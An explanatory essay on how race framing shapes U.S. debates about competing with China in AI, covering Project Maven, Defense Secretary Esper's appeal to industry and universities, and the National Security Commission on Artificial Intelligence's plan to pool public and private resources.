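# The U.S.-China AI race in national security debates and the case for pooling public and private resources

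## What is meant by an AI race with China

The AI race between the United States and China is their competition to develop artificial intelligence and use it in their economies and armed forces. American officials have called it a race since the late 2010s. In July 2025, President Donald Trump said at an event titled "Winning the AI Race" that "America is going to win it," according to Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025).

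Race framing means describing AI development as a contest that the United States or China will win, and drawing policy conclusions from that description. One such conclusion is that the United States should pool its resources, with government, companies and universities combining their money, talent, data and compute (the chips and data centers that train and run AI models) for a national purpose. Whether this conclusion follows depends a good deal on what "winning" means, and people in the debate use the word in at least four ways.

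### Four meanings of winning

Winning the race most often means being first to reach a new capability, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no agreed definition. Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under President Joe Biden, took it to mean models as smart as the smartest humans across a wide range of mental tasks in *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace podcast (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025). RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) says national security circles tend to picture a sprint to AGI, with a clear finish line and a result within a few years. If they are right, second place is worth very little and almost any haste is justified. The RAND paper instead expects a marathon in which the spread of AI matters more than its first appearance.

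Winning can also mean putting AI to military use faster than the other side. *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a think tank, applies this view to the Pentagon's 2026 AI plans. Its premise is that "the side that learns and fields the fastest wins." Success then depends on how quickly a promising tool moves from experiment to trusted use by combat units. A country with the best model in the world could lose this contest because its armed forces took three years to approve the software.

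In a third, economic sense, the winner is the country whose factories, hospitals and offices get the most out of AI, whoever invented it. Kahl considered this the area where China is best placed to pull ahead, noting that it installed about 300,000 industrial robots in 2024, compared with about 35,000 in the United States. He could imagine American companies leading in the most advanced models and selling AI services to the world while China dominates manufacturing.

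The fourth meaning is setting the world's AI standards. *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, a national strategy proposed by the consultancy American Global Strategies, quotes the claim in the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards." The worry is partly commercial and partly political. Countries that build on Chinese chips and models may depend on Beijing for decades. Kahl argued that the models also carry censorship abroad, because leading Chinese systems dodge questions about Tiananmen Square or the status of Taiwan. His students ran policy memos on a South China Sea crisis through one American and one Chinese model and got very different answers. This classroom exercise illustrates the concern but doesn't show how large the effect is on ordinary users.

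These meanings imply different policies. Someone who believes in the sprint will want more compute at home and export controls (government limits on selling chips, equipment or software abroad) to slow China. Faster military use depends mainly on procurement and testing, while economic use depends on training workers and building factories. Setting standards may require subsidizing exports to countries too poor to attract American companies on their own. Kahl also listed a "race to the bottom," which he thought the United States should avoid.

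### Arms races, sporting races and markets

In an arms race, states build up weapons or military technology in response to one another. Unlike a sporting race, an arms race has no course, finish line or rule for deciding who won, and it can continue for as long as both sides can pay for it.

In a January 2015 speech, published in Work and Palomeros (2015), *The Third U.S. Offset Strategy and its Implications for Partners and Allies*, then deputy secretary of defense Robert Work described how the United States used technology to offset Soviet military strength during the Cold War. In the early 1950s, President Dwight Eisenhower estimated that the United States and its allies would need 92 divisions to have any chance of checking 175 Soviet ones. They couldn't afford that many, so Eisenhower relied on the American lead in nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union built up its own arsenal, and by the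 1970s the American threat to use nuclear weapons first was no longer believable. The Pentagon then turned to conventional weapons accurate enough to hit almost exactly where they were aimed. It successfully tested such a system in 1982, and within two years the Soviet General Staff had concluded that these weapons could match the destructive effect of tactical nuclear ones. Work said that this advantage was also eroding by 2015.

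Axios concludes from such history that victories in earlier races "haven't lasted long or meant much." Work's account supports only part of this. No lead was permanent, but he credited the second one with nearly four decades of military advantage, long enough to be very valuable to the country that holds it. No lead in the Cold War ended the competition by itself.

Arms races often grow out of a security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make another feel threatened and respond in kind. Before 1914, Germany enlarged its navy, Britain saw the new fleet as a threat and built more battleships, and the costly competition continued until the First World War. Scholars disagree about whether arms races make war more likely. Some argue that racing can be sensible for a state that wants only security, for instance when it faces a rising adversary or when new technology makes its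 existing weapons obsolete. Supporters of the AI race believe the United States faces both conditions.

In commercial competition, by contrast, two firms can both make money, their customers usually benefit, and the loser gives up market share rather than its safety. AI development involves both commercial competition and rivalry between states, which is one reason the word "race" confuses people. Kahl observed that in Silicon Valley the word mostly refers to which company will come out ahead, and in Washington to which country. He and Chivvis agreed that competition with China has no end point, since China will not go away. Kahl added that broad agreement in Washington on competing hides the lack of any agreement on the end state.

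### How the phrase entered American policy

Work's 2015 speech defended what became known as the Third Offset Strategy, a third attempt to make up for an opponent's strengths with technology. Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel had announced it on November 15, 2014, partly in response to budget pressure. In remarks reported in Military Times' *Hagel launches plan to maintain high-tech military* (2014), he argued that the United States could not simply enlarge its forces or outspend its rivals, so the Pentagon would seek proposals from firms and universities "outside DoD's traditional orbit." He hoped to use technologies including robotics, autonomous systems, miniaturization, big data and 3D printing, according to The Japan Times' *Hagel announces push to boost U.S. military's technological edge* (2014). Artificial intelligence was not yet listed separately, though several of these technologies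 rely on it.

Work spoke of China as one of several potential competitors, along with Russia, Iran, North Korea and armed non-state groups, so he preferred the plural "offset strategies." The surprises that disrupted his department's planning in 2014 were Russia's seizure of Crimea, the Islamic State's advance in Iraq and the Ebola outbreak. The appeal for outside help therefore predates the idea of an AI race with China.

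In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*. Its opening lines, in one English version, refer to building the country's "first-mover advantage." OECD's *National New Generation AI Plan*, an entry in the organization's database of AI policies, lists the plan's targets. China's AI industry was to match its competitors by 2020, lead the world in some fields by 2025, and be the "primary" center of AI innovation by 2030. By then the core industry was to be worth 1 trillion yuan (about 130 billion euros) and related industries ten times as much.

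DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) appeared on August 1, twelve days after the plan's release, so American analysts could read the whole text almost at once. To people in Washington who already feared losing their technological edge, a rival government had now set a target year for its ambition. But the plan also covers education, regulation and ethical norms, and most of its numerical targets concern the size of an industry. How far the plan still describes China's aims is disputed.

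The 2018 National Defense Strategy then made rivalry between great powers the center of American military planning. The fight against terrorism had largely defined U.S. strategy since the September 11 attacks. Kahl dates the change to this document and the 2017 National Security Strategy. He doubted that Trump personally believed in the two documents, but the Biden administration kept their outlook. Its 2022 defense strategy called China the "pacing challenge," the military problem against which the Pentagon measures its progress. By then, both parties had accepted the rivalry that makes talk of a race persuasive.

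### Why civilian companies matter to the military

AI is a dual-use technology, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. Software that learns to recognize objects in pictures can sort family photographs or pick out people and vehicles in military drone video. Kahl thinks even "dual-use" is too narrow a term, and compares AI to electricity, which is used in everything. Under either description, a government that wants AI for its military has to deal with the companies that make it for civilian use.

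China's policy of military-civil fusion makes civilian technology and firms serve the armed forces. For example, a start-up can develop drones for civilian buyers, and the Chinese army can then buy them instead of waiting for a state-owned arms maker to design its own. Researchers at Georgetown University found in 2021 that most of the Chinese military's suppliers of AI equipment were private technology companies founded after 2010.

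American advocates of pooling often say the United States must match this policy. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* says China can set its technology companies to military work tomorrow, whereas the United States "has to pass a bill first." This overstates the American difficulty, because the Pentagon buys AI from private companies under existing law, through well over a thousand contracts in recent years. The more important difference is that an American company can usually refuse the work or negotiate its terms, so pooling in the United States depends on persuading and paying companies.

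That dependence is fairly new. The government paid for much of the military technology of the Cold War and set its specifications. Work recalled that military laboratories had generally developed the advances of the 1950s and 1970s, whereas the commercial sector was now driving robotics, advanced computing and big data. He also said that the Pentagon had to keep industry at a greater distance than before. People from industry had led its planning panels in the 1970s, but by 2015 officials could no longer allow this because it would give those people's companies an unfair advantage.

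The gap has since widened. Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build America's frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), mostly with private money. Three sources give a sense of the proportions, though each measures something different. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), covers private investment as well as federal contracts, grants and similar agreements. The National Science and Technology Council's *FY26 NITRD Budget Supplement* (2026) is the White House's own tally of research and development. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, searched federal contracts for descriptions that mention AI.

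| What the figure counts | Period | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. private investment in AI | 2025 | $285.9 billion | Stanford HAI |
| Federal AI contracts, grants and similar agreements | 2013–2024 | $20.4 billion | Stanford HAI |
| The same, latest single year | 2024 | $5.9 billion | Stanford HAI |
| Federal AI research and development, estimated | Fiscal 2025 | $4.2 billion | National Science and Technology Council |
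| Federal AI research and development, requested | Fiscal 2026 | $2.8 billion | National Science and Technology Council |
| Federal AI contracts, money committed | September 2023–March 2026 | $7.2 billion | Denford and colleagues |
| Federal AI contracts, maximum possible value | September 2023–March 2026 | $91.8 billion | Denford and colleagues |

The federal rows overlap, so adding them would count some money twice. Private investment in 2025 was nearly fifty times what federal agencies put into AI contracts and grants in 2024. The research request for fiscal 2026 was about a third below the previous year's estimate, and the White House sent it to Congress less than three months before Trump promised to win the race. The request is not a final budget, and the National Science and Technology Council notes that actual spending in high-priority areas tends to be higher. Still, the request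 is oddly low given the call for a national effort.

The Pentagon accounts for 98.9 percent of the $91.8 billion in possible value of the contracts that Denford and colleagues found by searching for the word "AI". Most of that sum is a spending limit that agencies may never reach, and the search will include some contracts where AI is a small part of the work. The Pentagon has also asked for $4.2 billion in fiscal 2027 for its own computing infrastructure, under a program that received nothing in the two previous years, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request*. For comparison, the backers of a single private venture, the Stargate data-center project, plan to invest between $100 billion and $500 billion by 2029, according to Stanford HAI.

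Supporters of pooling cite these proportions to argue that the United States cannot win without combining public and private resources, because the companies have the models, the compute and most of the engineers, while the government has the military missions, the national laboratories and data that no company can buy. Skeptics can answer that investment reached this scale without a national program. Critics of race framing argue that talk of a race weakens safeguards, meaning the rules, tests, contract limits and procedures that are supposed to keep AI systems from causing harm. To support that claim, they have to show that the framing changed decisions and was not just used to describe decisions that officials and companies would have made anyway.

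## The defense secretaries' appeal to industry and universities

Pooling government and private resources became a public controversy in 2018, when Google decided to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to search drone video. Defense officials spent much of the next two years trying to persuade technology companies not to follow Google's example. Defense Secretary Mark Esper made the fullest case in a speech on November 5, 2019, and four of his predecessors published their own version in February 2020.

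### Google and Project Maven

Robert Work, the deputy secretary who had defended the Third Offset Strategy, created Maven on April 26, 2017. In his memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team* (2017), he wrote that the Pentagon had to use AI "to maintain advantages over increasingly capable adversaries and competitors," but he didn't name China. Maven's first job was limited to software that would detect and classify objects in video from drones flying against the Islamic State and alert a human analyst. The military had far more video than its analysts could watch. Work later told a conference that three seven-person teams working constantly could get through about 15 percent of it, according to Defense One's *Google’s Withdrawal from Pentagon AI Project Risks US Lives, Says Work* (2018).

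Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the Maven team, explained the plan at another conference in 2017, which the Department of Defense covered in *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. The software would look for 38 classes of objects, and Cukor hoped one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. He said AI would not be selecting targets "any time soon." He also said "We are in an AI arms race," but the competitors he then described were the five biggest internet companies. He thought the Pentagon could build such a system only with commercial partners.

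Google won a Maven contract in September 2017 and tried to hide it by working through a Virginia contractor, ECS Federal, according to The Intercept (2018). Executives played down the deal as worth only $9 million, while the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. Google said the technology was for "non-offensive uses only," but The Intercept reported that the Pentagon wanted help interpreting drone images to aim bombing strikes better. Both descriptions can fit the same software, since finding a truck in a video can help the military either watch it or bomb it.

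The contract became public in March 2018. In April more than 3,000 employees signed a letter to chief executive Sundar Pichai, which Global News printed in full in *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project*. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, had assured staff that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signers replied that this ruled out only a few direct uses, and that the military could easily use the software for those tasks once it had it. They also argued that Google would lose its users' trust and its ability to hire because of the contract, and that the company could not outsource moral responsibility for what it built. The letter did not mention China, and it asked Pichai to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology."

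Their prediction about later uses was right. The encyclopedia article *Project Maven* reports that the Pentagon says the program helped target American airstrikes in Iraq, Syria and Yemen in 2024, years after Google left the project.

*Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reported that the number of signers grew to about 4,000 and that about a dozen employees resigned. More than 700 academics signed a separate letter. On June 1, Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019. Six days later, in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, Greene (2018) announced that the company would not support the use of AI for "weaponized systems." Google still finished the contracted work, and Greene said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, productivity tools and healthcare.

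### How Pentagon leaders answered

Work, who had left office in July 2017, was one of the first to reply in public. In June 2018, he asked what the protesters would say if their work saved 500 American lives, or 500 allied lives. He also pointed out that Google had opened an AI research center in China the year before. He said the Chinese military would use anything the center produced because of military-civil fusion.

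Defense One reported how other speakers at the event responded to Work's argument. Heather Roff, a researcher at Cambridge University, thought that counting lives saved hid a technology's later effects, and that a multinational company that helped the American defense industry might end up helping other countries too. Josh Marcuse, who ran the staff of the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, wanted companies involved because military AI is dangerous even when done properly and they could help the Pentagon use it safely. Marcuse's answer to a worried engineer is better than Work's because it treats the worry as a reason to take part, but it depends on companies having some say over how the military uses their work.

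General Joseph Dunford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was blunter, telling a forum in Halifax that November, "We are the good guys" (Breaking Defense, 2018). He said he had "a hard time" with companies that worked hard to enter the Chinese market and then refused to work with the American military.

The dispute reached the Senate on March 14, 2019, when Acting Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan complained of Google's "support to China and their lack of support for the Department of Defense," according to Doubleday's *Acting SECDEF rebukes Google's 'lack of support' for DOD* (2019). Senator Josh Hawley asked whether Google was refusing to work with the Pentagon while its work in China benefited the Chinese government, according to the transcript in his office's *Chair of Joint Chiefs Declares Google Providing “Direct Benefit” to China’s Military* (2019). Shanahan wouldn't go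 that far, and said he hadn't heard the word "refuse." Joint Chiefs Chairman Joseph Dunford first said that Google was "indirectly benefitting" the Chinese military, then moments later called it "more of a direct benefit." Neither man gave an example in the exchange. Later that month, ahead of a meeting with Google executives, Dunford said the issue was "our business ventures in China" in general, according to Nextgov's *‘This is Not About Me and Google,’ Says Dunford* (2019).

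The officials combined two complaints, about Google's Chinese center and its withdrawal from Maven, though Google could have resolved either one without the other. They had a fair point about consistency, because a company willing to do research under an authoritarian government with a policy of military-civil fusion was poorly placed to refuse its own government on moral grounds. But Google could have answered that point just as well by leaving China as by helping the Pentagon.

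### Esper's argument, step by step

Esper's speech gave the appeal a more general form. He was speaking to a conference of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress had set up, and he didn't mention Google. Han, in *US military needs help from private firms and universities to beat China*, reported the speech as a request for exactly that help. The official transcript, *Remarks by Secretary Esper at National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, contains the following argument, though Esper did not number the steps:

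1. The first nation to harness AI will have a decisive advantage on the battlefield for many years.
2. China intends to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Beijing can coerce its companies and universities into helping.
3. American companies can choose whom they work with.
4. Armed forces around the world will use AI whatever those companies decide.
5. American companies and universities should therefore choose to help their own country's military.

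Esper supported the first premise with two examples. In the Gulf War of 1991, where he served as an infantry officer, American forces used laser-guided bombs, stealth aircraft and GPS to defeat Iraq within days. Rivals then tried to catch up. On July 11, 2014, Russian drones, cyberattacks and artillery stopped a Ukrainian offensive in a few minutes, killing dozens of soldiers and wounding hundreds. The examples are 23 years apart, so a technological lead can last a long time, but AI did not decide either one. Esper also warned that China believed it could "leapfrog" current American technology to the next generation. If latecomers can do that, being first matters less than his premise requires.

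The military AI tools he describes would make an army better every year it used them, but it's similarly unclear why the first army to have them would stay ahead for decades. Software could predict when a vehicle needs repair or help audit the Pentagon. In a tank, it could tell a civilian truck from an enemy vehicle within milliseconds and turn the gun, leaving a person to decide whether to fire.

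The contrast between Beijing's coercion and American choice also needs qualifying. A government that can compel a company to work for it may not get good work, and American companies' freedom to refuse has limits. According to Senator Markey's office, the Pentagon threatened in 2026 to invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defense, when Anthropic refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

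Premise four is probably the most persuasive part. If the military will use AI in any case, an engineer who refuses military work does not keep AI out of war. The refusal may also leave soldiers with worse software, which could mistake a civilian truck for an enemy vehicle more often. But if other firms will do the work anyway, the country loses little when one company declines. The Google employees knew that Microsoft and Amazon were also involved in Maven, but still held their own company responsible for what it built.

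Someone who accepts all four premises can still ask what "help" means. A company might sell the Pentagon office software and refuse weapons work, as Google did in 2018, or accept weapons work with limits in the contract. Esper did not discuss such terms or ask anyone to give up safeguards. He said he was "very pleased" with the ethical principles for military AI that the Defense Innovation Board had proposed the week before.

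He also described obstacles other than reluctant companies. He asked Congress for predictable budgets, admitted that the Pentagon could not match private salaries, and called its buying culture too averse to risk. When his interviewer asked for good examples of government, universities and industry working together, he replied, "I wish I had some at hand." He then cited an Army AI task force at Carnegie Mellon University, which he had already mentioned, and the Army's work in Austin, Texas.

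### Detroit and Sputnik

To show what a national effort could achieve, Esper recalled how "the titans of industry and hard-working patriots answered the call" and turned Detroit into the arsenal of democracy during the Second World War. The comparison fits in one important way, because the military needed skills that it lacked and civilian companies had, as it does now with AI.

In early 1942, the federal government ordered Detroit's carmakers to stop making civilian cars. It also paid for most of the country's new war plants and bought what they produced. That is much closer to compulsion than to the free choice Esper praised in the same speech. Detroit's special skill was mass production. Ford, for example, built thousands of B-24 bombers to another company's design. The Detroit analogy therefore suits chips, data centers and cheap drones, which a country needs in large numbers, better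 than it suits frontier models, which a few companies develop and then copy at almost no cost.

Esper's other example was the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. The United States responded by creating NASA and the research agency now called DARPA, and in Esper's words "took control of the space race." The example fits his appeal to universities well, because Washington also responded by spending heavily on science and education. But that money was public, unlike most of the money behind AI, and the companies that built the rockets were government contractors. An official who followed the Sputnik example closely would start by asking Congress for far more research money.

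The space race also counts against Esper's first premise, that "whoever gets there first is going to dominate." He asked his audience to "set aside Sputnik," but the Soviet Union launched the first satellite and, in 1961, put the first human into orbit. The United States started second and still put the first people on the Moon in 1969. This is good evidence that a country can recover from a late start by pooling its resources, and it gives little support to the idea that coming first is decisive.

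### Four former secretaries on values and standards

On February 27, 2020, Ash Carter, William Cohen, Chuck Hagel and Leon Panetta published *America Must Shape the World's AI Norms — or Dictators Will* in Defense One. All four had served as defense secretary under Democratic presidents, though Cohen and Hagel were Republicans. To them, winning meant setting the world's standards, and they were less concerned than Esper with who would reach a capability first.

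The former secretaries argued that developers build their values into products whether they mean to or not. A phone company, for instance, decides whether its software will stop apps from turning on the camera without the owner's permission. The secretaries warned that AI from authoritarian governments and the companies they finance would favor surveillance and central control, and that societies that built on it would gradually take on those values. They wanted the United States to lead in research, offer the world systems that reflect democratic values, and lead the discussion of standards together with its allies.

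They called on Americans in universities, industry and elsewhere to work together. Their request for public money was more precise than Esper's, because they said the Pentagon should invest where private companies have little incentive to do so. This is a familiar economic argument for public spending, and it would hold even if China had no AI program.

In their Defense One article, the former secretaries also asked the Pentagon to lead in setting standards for the "ethical and safe use of AI," so that military AI would not raise the risk of escalation and would behave as its users intend. The Pentagon had issued ethics guidelines that same week, which the former secretaries called "only a start." They were asking for more safeguards than the military had, which is evidence against the claim that race framing always serves to weaken safeguards.

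The former secretaries assumed that leadership and high standards go together, and did not discuss what should happen when they conflict. For example, their article gives no rule for deciding whether to spend six more months testing a targeting system to make it safer while China fields its own. They also wrote that AI respects liberty "if designed with American values," but American companies can build surveillance tools too. The Google employees had objected to one such tool for the American military.

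### Later appeals, and Google's return

Some officials wanted better technology but did not express alarm about China. Lloyd Austin, then defense secretary, told a conference in December 2021 that "China is not 10 feet tall" and that America does not fear competition (Baldor, 2021, *The defense secretary's plan for China includes better tech, less panic*).

Panetta returned to Esper's wartime comparison in about November 2022 on Building the Base, a podcast from Business Executives for National Security. Asked about technology companies' growing interest in defense, he said that the public and private sectors both had a responsibility to respond to a crisis, and that together they could again be the "arsenal of democracy." He was speaking of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and of autocracy in general, so his remarks are evidence that he supports pooling resources, but not of his views on AI.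 He also said there is "nothing like a good crisis" to get people's attention, which he called unfortunate. One sincere reason for officials to talk of a race is that they think people won't act without one.

Esper modified his argument after leaving office. In an interview for Semafor's *Ex-Pentagon chief* (2023), he still wanted the United States to "get there first" and then dominate. But he now expected an "ongoing race" lasting decades, whose outcome might be harder to judge than that of the race to build the atomic bomb. This is hard to reconcile with his 2019 speech, which treated getting there first as decisive. He also blamed the Defense Department more than before, saying it had trouble adopting innovations that American companies were already producing. He said Beijing was outspending Washington on AI by three to one, but that figure compares only government spending and leaves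 out private investment.

People other than the former defense secretaries raised the same themes in 2025. Radha Plumb, the Pentagon's chief AI officer in the last year of the Biden administration, called for "an all-hands-on-deck moment" for government and industry, according to Defense One's *‘All hands on deck' moment in the US-China AI race*. She warned against both leaving AI entirely unregulated and regulating it so heavily that people avoid it or use it in secret. That November, the Breaking Defense essay *To Compete with China on Military AI, U.S. Should Set the Standards* (2025) revived the former secretaries' 2020 argument and criticized the White House's AI Action Plan for largely sidestepping rules on military use.

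In March 2026, a month into the American war with Iran, Esper said he hoped the military was using the latest AI there, according to Axios' *I don't think it's near an end any time soon*. He then asked why the military should not use an autonomous system if it was less likely to kill a civilian than a 19-year-old infantryman was. He seems to have become more open to autonomy since 2019, when he left the decision to fire with a person. His question is reasonable, but only careful testing can show whether a given system meets his condition, so his own argument requires safeguards before the system is used.

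By then Google had changed its position. It removed its pledge against AI weapons from its website in February 2025, and in 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose," according to Nolan (2026) in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. Roughly a thousand employees signed a letter against the deal, but management did not give way. The agreement states that the technology should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan that this provision does not bind the Pentagon and that Google must adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

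Nolan's reporting suggests that Google's decision had causes other than the secretaries' appeal. Competitors had already accepted similar terms, and refusing them carried legal and business risks. Layoffs had weakened employees' position, and a former engineer who resigned over Maven said that Google had also closed many of the internal mailing lists staff once used to organize. Talk of a race with China may have made military work more respectable in Silicon Valley, as Esper believed in 2023, but Google's decision doesn't show how much. The terms of the deal fall well short of the standards the four former secretaries wanted.

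### What the former officials stood to gain

Several of those who made these appeals held paid or advisory roles in related fields. When Work criticized Google in 2018, he had recently joined the board of advisers of Govini, a data company. Panetta joined the advisory board of a center for technology diplomacy at Purdue University in December 2021, according to the Krach Institute's *Leon Panetta, Former Defense Secretary and CIA Director* (2021). In the announcement, which Semiconductor Digest also carried, he warned of China's "techno-economic aggression." Robert Gates, another former secretary, was a partner in a consulting firm when he spoke on a panel about American competitiveness, according to the transcript of Aspen Security Forum's *Fortifying America's Future*. Neither Panetta's role nor Gates's is evidence of a stake in military AI.

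Esper has the most direct interest. He was an executive at the arms maker Raytheon before he entered government. In 2022 he became chairman of the national security practice at Red Cell Partners, which creates and funds new companies. One of them, DEFCON AI, signed a $5 million contract with the Air Force that November to improve military logistics, including for a possible conflict with China. Esper also led an Atlantic Council task force that recommended more flexible funding for new weapons, which could help firms like Red Cell's. Semafor noted that his job gave him "obvious reasons" to want more AI start-ups working with the military. The drone maker Skydio sponsored the 2026 event where he spoke about autonomous systems.

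Esper made the argument as defense secretary, more than two years before he joined Red Cell, so these roles can't explain where it came from, and they don't make it wrong. They matter more for specific recommendations. Many people with no financial stake can judge whether China threatens the United States, but outsiders will find it harder to check a claim that the Pentagon should buy faster from start-ups, a change that would benefit Esper's employer. Each new appeal also may not be independent support, because conferences and podcasts on defense technology tend to invite people who work in it.

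A defense secretary's reputation does not guarantee good technical judgment. William Perry, a former defense secretary, and James Mattis, who later became one, served on the board of Theranos, the blood-testing company whose founder went to prison for defrauding investors.

Google had money at stake too, first in the Maven contract and later in keeping the government as a customer. Former officials don't always side with the Pentagon. In April 2026, a group of former secretaries of the armed services backed Anthropic in its legal dispute with the department, according to MLex's *Former US military secretaries say designating Anthropic risk weakens military* (2026).

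## The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and its plan

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) hosted Esper's speech in November 2019. Sixteen months later, it published its own plan for pooling public and private resources, with the dollar figures and deadlines that Esper had left out. Congress later gave the chip industry more money than the commission had asked for, but its funding for AI research stayed far below the commission's target.

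### Who sat on the commission

Congress created the commission in the defense authorization act that President Trump signed in August 2018. The commission's *Final Report* says the law required it to study how the United States could advance AI for national security. The study was to cover research funding, training, data sharing, ethics and the risks of military use. Leaders of six congressional committees chose twelve of the fifteen members, the defense secretary chose two, and the commerce secretary chose one.

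Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission. Robert Work, who had created Project Maven as deputy defense secretary, was vice chair. Four members were serving executives of companies that sell cloud computing, which means renting out data centers over the internet. Andrew Jassy ran Amazon's cloud business, Safra Catz was chief executive of Oracle, and Eric Horvitz was Microsoft's chief scientific officer. Andrew Moore led AI at Google's cloud business, the division that had given up Maven.

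Chris Darby headed In-Q-Tel, a venture fund that invests on behalf of American intelligence agencies. Gilman Louie, its first chief executive, had become a private investor. The other seven members came from universities, research institutes, a NASA laboratory and earlier government jobs. The membership was itself a small example of pooling, since the government needed advice from people who understood the technology and many of them worked for its suppliers.

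### The lawsuit over closed meetings

The commission started work in the spring of 2019 and met behind closed doors. That September, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit research group, asked for its records and for access to its meetings. The commission acknowledged the request but gave no other answer, and EPIC sued two weeks later.

EPIC's *Complaint for Injunctive, Mandamus, and Declaratory Relief* (2019) relied mainly on two laws. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request an agency's existing records. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires many groups that advise the government to announce their meetings, open them to the public and publish their papers.

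In December 2019, Judge Trevor McFadden of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that the Freedom of Information Act applied to the commission (EPIC, 2019). The government then argued that this ruling exempted the commission from the Federal Advisory Committee Act. McFadden disagreed in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He compared the commission to Janus, the two-faced Roman god, and held that it had to obey both laws.

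The commission held its first public meeting on July 20, 2020, and had given EPIC thousands of pages of records by then, according to EPIC's *AI Commission Holds First Public Meeting* (2020). The two sides settled their records dispute a year later, and EPIC called the case "a great success" in Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021).

In their final report, the commissioners called transparency one of their two guiding principles. They counted five public sessions with about 15 hours of deliberation, more than 2,500 pages released on request and more than 700 pages of drafts posted for comment. That is a good record for the commission's last year, but the public sessions began only after the court ruling. By then the commission had already sent Congress its March 2020 recommendations, which included a shared computing service for researchers that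 the government would build partly on commercial clouds. So before outsiders could watch it deliberate, the commission had settled on an idea that could bring business to four members' employers.

### What the commissioners wanted

The commission released its final report, of about 750 pages, on March 1, 2021. The commissioners warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade "if current trends do not change," and set out a plan for the president and Congress. They said the AI race was unlike the race to the Moon, but they followed the Sputnik example more closely than Esper had by asking for a great deal of public research money. NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* notes that federal research spending rose from 1.3 percent of GDP in 1957, the year of Sputnik, to 1.86 percent in 1964. By 2017 it had fallen to 0.61 percent, and the commissioners wanted at least 1 percent.

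The commissioners argued for pooling public and private resources partly because a few companies in a few cities did most American AI development, and they focused on techniques with commercial uses. Professors and new PhDs were leaving universities for these companies, while start-ups struggled to pay for enough computing power to compete. The commissioners concluded that a country that left research mostly to the private sector "will not win this strategic competition."

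Most of the figures below come from the commission's blueprint for Congress. Peterson (2021) reported the target for military research, and Defense Daily took the chip figure from a draft of the report.

| Purpose | Amount requested | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian AI research | $32 billion a year | By fiscal 2026 | NSCAI |
| Military AI research | $8 billion a year | By 2025 | Peterson |
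| A National Technology Foundation | $20 billion a year | By fiscal 2026 | NSCAI |
| Thirty more AI research institutes | $600 million in total | Fiscal 2022–2024 | NSCAI |
| Shared computing for researchers | $30 million a year at first | Once a roadmap was ready | NSCAI |
| Chip research and manufacturing | About $30 billion extra | Over five years | Defense Daily |

Civilian research would grow fastest. The government spent about $1 billion on it in fiscal 2020, and doubling that every year for five years would bring it to $32 billion, close to what the government spends on biomedical research. The new foundation would pay for the expensive stage between a laboratory result and a working product. The commissioners called an initial $40 billion a "modest down payment" and expected hundreds of billions in federal spending to follow, according to The Washington Times (2021). VentureBeat reported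 that they hoped politicians would see the spending as their predecessors had seen the interstate highways in the 1950s.

The shared computing service, called the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), was a tiny part of the budget. It would give researchers and students outside the biggest companies and richest universities access to computing power, data and training. Private partners would add to the public money. The commissioners preferred using existing facilities and commercial clouds to building a new government data center with high start-up costs.

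NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* proposed a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House to coordinate the commission's plan. The vice president would chair it, and a new presidential assistant would run it day to day. The council would write a national technology strategy and settle conflicts between security, economic and scientific aims.

The commissioners thought a shortage of skilled people was the greatest obstacle to military use of AI. They wanted a Digital Service Academy to train government technologists, a civilian reserve corps for experts from companies and universities, and a separate corps for technologists already in government. They also asked Congress to fund thousands of fellowships and to make it easier for highly skilled immigrants to come and stay.

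The commission wanted the Pentagon to reach "military AI readiness" by 2025. This would require common digital infrastructure, staff who understood the technology, faster purchasing and new ways of fighting. The Pentagon would also have to give up some older weapons that were poorly suited to AI. The commissioners told the Pentagon to set its own performance goals for readiness, so it is hard to say whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

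### How the plan differed from military-civil fusion

In its chapter on competition and cooperation, NSCAI called for a better balance between government, industry and academia. The commissioners expected the objection that a plan for the government to "orchestrate" the work of companies and universities can sound like China's own policy. They wrote that they did not want the state to direct the economy or to copy military-civil fusion.

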